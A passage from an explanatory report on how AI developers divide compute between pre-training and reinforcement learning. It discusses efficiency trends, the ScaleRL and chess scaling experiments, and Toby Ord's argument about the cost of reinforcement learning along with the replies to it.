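These figures are rough because the 29% comes from other text and much smaller models. Even so, on any of these assumptions, OpenAI's standard releases gained less than a factor of two in effective compute during the first period, which lasted almost three years. If its efficiency improved at all, the later models must have used about as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 or less, though a tokenizer change could also hide some of the gain. The second period is too uncertain to interpret closely because the estimate varies tenfold depending on the floor.

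Outside estimates of efficiency make the larger figures less surprising. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. Moonshot's more recent gain from Kimi K2 to K3 was similar, at about 2.5 times. A threefold efficiency gain and a training run five times larger would together multiply effective compute by fifteen, close to the middle row, without any sudden breakthrough.

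According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-running research and investment in compute, and only part of it to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In a separate report that month, OpenAI's staff said that every idea the pre-training team considered important for GPT-6 Astra came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and some said that Codex had supplied a key insight. If that continues, better base models could speed up the research that produces the next ones, which could keep the trend steep after the backlog runs out.

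Google makes a similar claim but has published less data to support it. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited better pre-training and better post-training, and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154. His statement is evidence that a second laboratory saw no sign of pre-training gains ending. But Google published neither the loss nor the training compute, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from scale or better methods.

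### Is the gain worth the price?

A developer pays for a pre-training run once, but a larger model also costs more for every token it generates. GPT-4.5 failed mainly because of this running cost. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because additional post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. This cost advantage may not last. Ord has argued that reinforcement learning yields far less information per unit of compute than pre-training does.

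The gain from a given amount of pre-training also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) collects scores from thousands of models and estimates, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that only the best post-trained models reach. It fits an S-shaped curve to these scores, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. In an invented example, if the best models score 50% at some level of compute, three successive tenfold increases might take them to 80%, 94% and 98.5%. The first increase adds 30 points, while the third adds fewer than 5 and requires a hundred times as much additional compute as the first.

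The team fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. For most tasks the boundary barely moved, so the pre-training budget still limited what a developer could achieve, even with later post-training methods. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where the boundary kept rising. Mathematics is also where reinforcement learning has had the most effect. This may help explain why Ivanov's models improved so much at a fixed loss, if the tests behind the ECI lean towards mathematics and programming.

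When scores on a test level off, this shows only that the test has become too easy. An increase in compute that adds one point on an old benchmark can also let a model sometimes solve a harder kind of problem that it never solved before. Pachocki reports such a change in OpenAI's internal tests on unsolved mathematics, where important results came in quick succession after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model running as about 10,000 agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Long proofs need many correct steps in a row, so a small improvement at each step could produce a jump like this one.

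The loss did not show in advance where the jump would come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. The internal model's loss is 0.732, so it needs to fall by another 0.032 to enter that range, less than the drop between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer deciding whether to pay for the next run can forecast its loss fairly well, but has to guess at much of the benefit.

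## How is compute best divided between pre-training and post-training?

A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger base model, give a smaller one more reinforcement learning, or have the finished model generate more tokens per answer. No laboratory has published a controlled comparison of these choices at frontier scale. The evidence is what companies have done, experiments on much smaller models, and a few OpenAI charts whose meaning is disputed.

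### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5. GPT-5 very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training.

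Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the saving varies by benchmark. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

This explains how OpenAI could get a better model for less, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI mainly attributes that to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning takes many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and OpenAI may not have had enough problems to train on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large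 model into a small one. All of this was inferred by outsiders, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The saving could not last, because reinforcement learning is cheap to scale up only while it is a small part of the total. The table sets pre-training compute at 1:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in total from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
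| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer would move from the first row to the third in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-6 Astra. The loss of Astra's base model is far below GPT-4.5's, which fits the forecast, though better methods could explain part of the difference.

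### How much goes to reinforcement learning

Few companies disclose the split. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. By December 2025, DeepSeek was reporting a post-training budget for V3.2 that exceeded 10% of its pre-training cost. xAI appears to have gone further. Its launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart that Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reads as showing that reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. The chart had no numbers, so this is only a rough indication.

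These figures also measure different things. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses a GPU less efficiently than pre-training does. If reinforcement learning ran at half the efficiency of pre-training, a stage that took 10% as many GPU-hours would perform only 5% as many operations.

The final training run is itself a small part of the cost of research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared estimates for OpenAI with figures that two Chinese companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

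| Company | Annual spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its final-run total is a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%. A stage that cost little in the final run may therefore have been expensive to develop, but these figures do not divide the experimental work by stage.

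### Predicting a long run from its first half

To decide whether more reinforcement learning is worth buying, a developer needs a forecast of what it will do. Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find a curve that could supply one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped.

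Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a recipe can do well early and then stall. Suppose two recipes both start at 30% and both have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint at 4,000:

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
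| 16,000 | 48.8% | 54.0% |
| 100,000 | 49.8% | 58.8% |

A developer who compared them at 1,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a large run.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, where they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the ceiling. Each forecast used the early part of a run to predict the rest of that run, rather than using separate small runs to predict a large one. The forecasts covered performance on new problems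 from the same collection as the training problems.

Most changes to the reinforcement learning recipe affected how fast the model approached its performance ceiling. A few, such as larger batches and longer responses, raised the ceiling. Calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one test, though this made little difference once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A better base model can therefore replace a good deal of reinforcement learning.

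In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested these forecasts by training Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitting an S-curve, and continuing to 350 steps, which took nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up in mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the first 200 steps about as well as the S-curve. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A good fit to the early part of a run may therefore be a poor guide to how near the ceiling is.

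### Chess: varying both stages

ScaleRL takes the base model as given. To find the best division of compute, researchers have to vary both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. Shen and colleagues varied both in small models that play chess.

They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, and pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. SFT then taught the models to reason in chess notation by writing out several ways the game might continue before choosing one. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on puzzles with a single best line of play, and rewarded the model only if it found every move. They took checkpoints of four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, at different stages of pre-training, which gave 36 combinations of pre-training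 and reinforcement learning.

With a small total compute budget, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning increased. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

Their runs were too short to show a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues described each one with a straight line, which approximates the middle of the S-curve:

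R = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the pass@1 score at a chosen reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, C_ref. B is now the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

R_ref and the slope B both depend on pre-training. Checkpoints with lower pre-training loss had a higher R_ref, and the two rankings matched more closely after more reinforcement learning, with the rank correlation rising in magnitude from 0.93 to 0.99. Scores before reinforcement learning tracked loss less closely, so a quick test after SFT could mislead a developer about which checkpoint to continue with. B was steeper for checkpoints trained on more tokens, with a correlation of 0.84 between B and the logarithm of the token count. Parameter count had a weaker effect.

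An invented example shows how these two effects determine the best division. In each row a developer spends the whole budget, either stopping pre-training at an early checkpoint or continuing to a later one. R_ref is the score after 1 unit of reinforcement learning:

| Total budget | Checkpoint | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | R_ref | B | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Early | 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 20 + 8 × 0.70 = 25.6 |
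| 10 | Late | 9 | 1 | 28 | 10 | 28 + 10 × 0 = 28.0 |
| 100 | Early | 50 | 50 | 44 | 16 | 44 + 16 × 1.70 = 71.2 |
| 100 | Late | 90 | 10 | 47 | 18 | 47 + 18 × 1 = 65.0 |

With a budget of 10, the late checkpoint is better, because the extra pre-training raises R_ref by 8 points and five times as much reinforcement learning would add less than 6. With a budget of 100, stopping pre-training early is better. Further pre-training raises R_ref by only 3 points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds more than it does with a budget of 10, because both checkpoints have seen more text.

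Shen and colleagues combined their law with a formula like Chinchilla's to predict results for budgets and model sizes they had not tested. The predicted best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Planning for reinforcement learning did not noticeably change the best balance between parameters and tokens in pre-training.

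The results above are for a single attempt. Post-training clearly raised pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct) only in the smallest model, so further pre-training was often the better use of compute for that measure. A developer who can check many attempts automatically and keep the best should probably put more into pre-training than one whose users see a single answer.

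The probabilities of individual moves help explain the difference. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

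The team then tested the law on mathematics. They pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and gave 14 checkpoints the same SFT and reinforcement learning. Later checkpoints again scored higher and improved faster. All 14 came from one run, in which loss fell as the token count rose, so this test can't separate the effect of loss from that of token count.

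The percentages should not be applied to frontier models, because chess requires no general knowledge, every puzzle has a definite answer, and the largest model was thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. A fault in how SFT handled long sequences also held back the smaller models especially. The direction of the result is more likely to carry over, because it follows from diminishing returns to pre-training.

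### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Ord argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning will soon take very large amounts of compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on the AIME mathematics competition. In one, using 100 times as much compute at inference, when the finished model writes its answer, raises the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises it only from 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate: the score rises from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases 10,000-fold.

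Ord then compares this with pre-training, which OpenAI scaled up about a hundredfold between GPT generations. Other researchers have estimated that such an increase improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation. Ord thinks developers had already scaled it up by about that much by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would be impossible.

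His other claim is that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model that he takes to be its base. He estimated how much it would have gained if it had written no more tokens than before, and attributed the rest to longer reasoning:

| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) |
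|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 |

The longer reasoning took up to about 30 times as many tokens, which add to the cost every time someone uses the model.

Ord's figures imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about as much as tripling the tokens per answer. Suppose a developer has spent $2 million on reinforcement learning and expects to spend $300 million running the model. Tripling the tokens would add $600 million to that:

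| Increase in spending on reinforcement learning | Added cost | Cost of tripling the tokens instead |
|---|---|---|
| From $2 million to $20 million | $18 million | $600 million |
| From $20 million to $200 million | $180 million | $600 million |
| From $200 million to $2 billion | $1.8 billion | $600 million |

The first two increases cost less than tripling the tokens, but the third costs more unless the model has many more users. With ten times the usage, tripling the tokens would cost $6 billion, more than even the third increase. If Ord is right about longer reasoning, however, running the model will cost more in either case.

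### Replies to Ord

The main weakness of Ord's estimate is the data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, which also have few data points. It adds that better methods can change the slope of the scaling curve. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the curve for ScaleRL was more than twice as steep as the one for GRPO, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used. If frontier methods have improved as much, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's estimate shrinks to a hundredfold one, and reinforcement learning scales as well as inference. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient for o1 and o3, because it was still a small part of the cost.

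Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but it doubts that the cost will persist. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost had still fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that small distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than in other work. Existing abilities become cheaper as a result, but a developer still pays the full price for long reasoning when an ability is new.

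In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *How well does RL scale*, a reader made a different objection, that reinforcement learning also raises the score at which additional inference stops helping. On this view, no amount of extra thinking would let an early version of Grok 4 match the finished one, and estimates of how much inference compute can replace a given amount of reinforcement learning compute apply only to tasks that both models can do. Ord replied that he was not saying companies would stop using reinforcement learning, only that most of its benefits also required more compute at inference.

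Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information the model gets from each attempt, since a long solution may receive only a single grade of right or wrong. A commenter noted that a constant disadvantage would make reinforcement learning require more compute throughout, but would not flatten its slope. The slope flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training, as it does when attempts get longer. In DeepSeek-R1's training, responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. Ord accepted that this could be a large part of the explanation. If so, developers could improve the scaling by controlling the length of responses.

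OpenAI's pre-training loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, which also weakens Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled and left inference as the main way to turn compute into capability. Epoch AI's figures only partly address his point about recurring costs, which does not depend on that premise.

### Dividing the reinforcement learning budget

A developer who has decided how much compute to use for reinforcement learning still has to divide it between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) varied this division while keeping total compute roughly constant. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using LoRA adapters and two attempts per problem.

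For the 3-billion-parameter model, simple automatic checks used almost no compute, and training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each reasoning step, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring used so much of the compute. On tests, final answers were usually most accurate with the largest share for updates, but a model that judged the quality of the reasoning gave its highest scores to a middle share.

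The best versions with each kind of reward had accuracies between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a range smaller than the variation of about 2 points expected from chance alone. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim to have found a general rule. The safer conclusion is that two runs with the same total compute can differ greatly in how much the model practised and how much it learned from that practice.

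*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends spreading attempts over more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and making more attempts at each problem when it allows many. Khatri and colleagues found that this choice hardly mattered between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they suggest that it might matter with much larger batches.

### Environments, data, time and serving cost

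Developers may be unable to use the theoretically best division because they run short of reinforcement learning tasks before they run short of GPUs. Khatri and colleagues reused about 53,000 problems many times. Suitable tasks are even scarcer for software projects and office work. One commenter on Ord's essay expects developers to spend more on tasks as compute becomes the larger expense, which should improve the returns on both tasks and compute.

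Another commenter estimated that pre-training would run out of natural text at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, hundreds or thousands of times the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. The same commenter argued that reinforcement learning could end up using most of the compute even if it were an inefficient way to improve general ability, because some skills, such as working in a particular software environment, barely appear in ordinary text.

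Time also limits the choice. A developer can speed up a reinforcement learning step by generating more attempts in parallel, but each step normally builds on the last, and a long attempt can delay the next update. Two plans with equal compute can therefore finish weeks apart, which matters to a company trying to release a model before its competitors.

The compute needed to run a model can also outweigh the compute saved in training. Llama 4 Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, but it uses 17 billion parameters per token instead of 8 billion, so generating each token takes about twice the compute. Distilling Scout into a smaller model would save some of that compute, but it would require more training and might lose some ability. The best choice depends heavily on how many tokens users will request over the model's lifetime, which the developer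 has to guess before pre-training starts.
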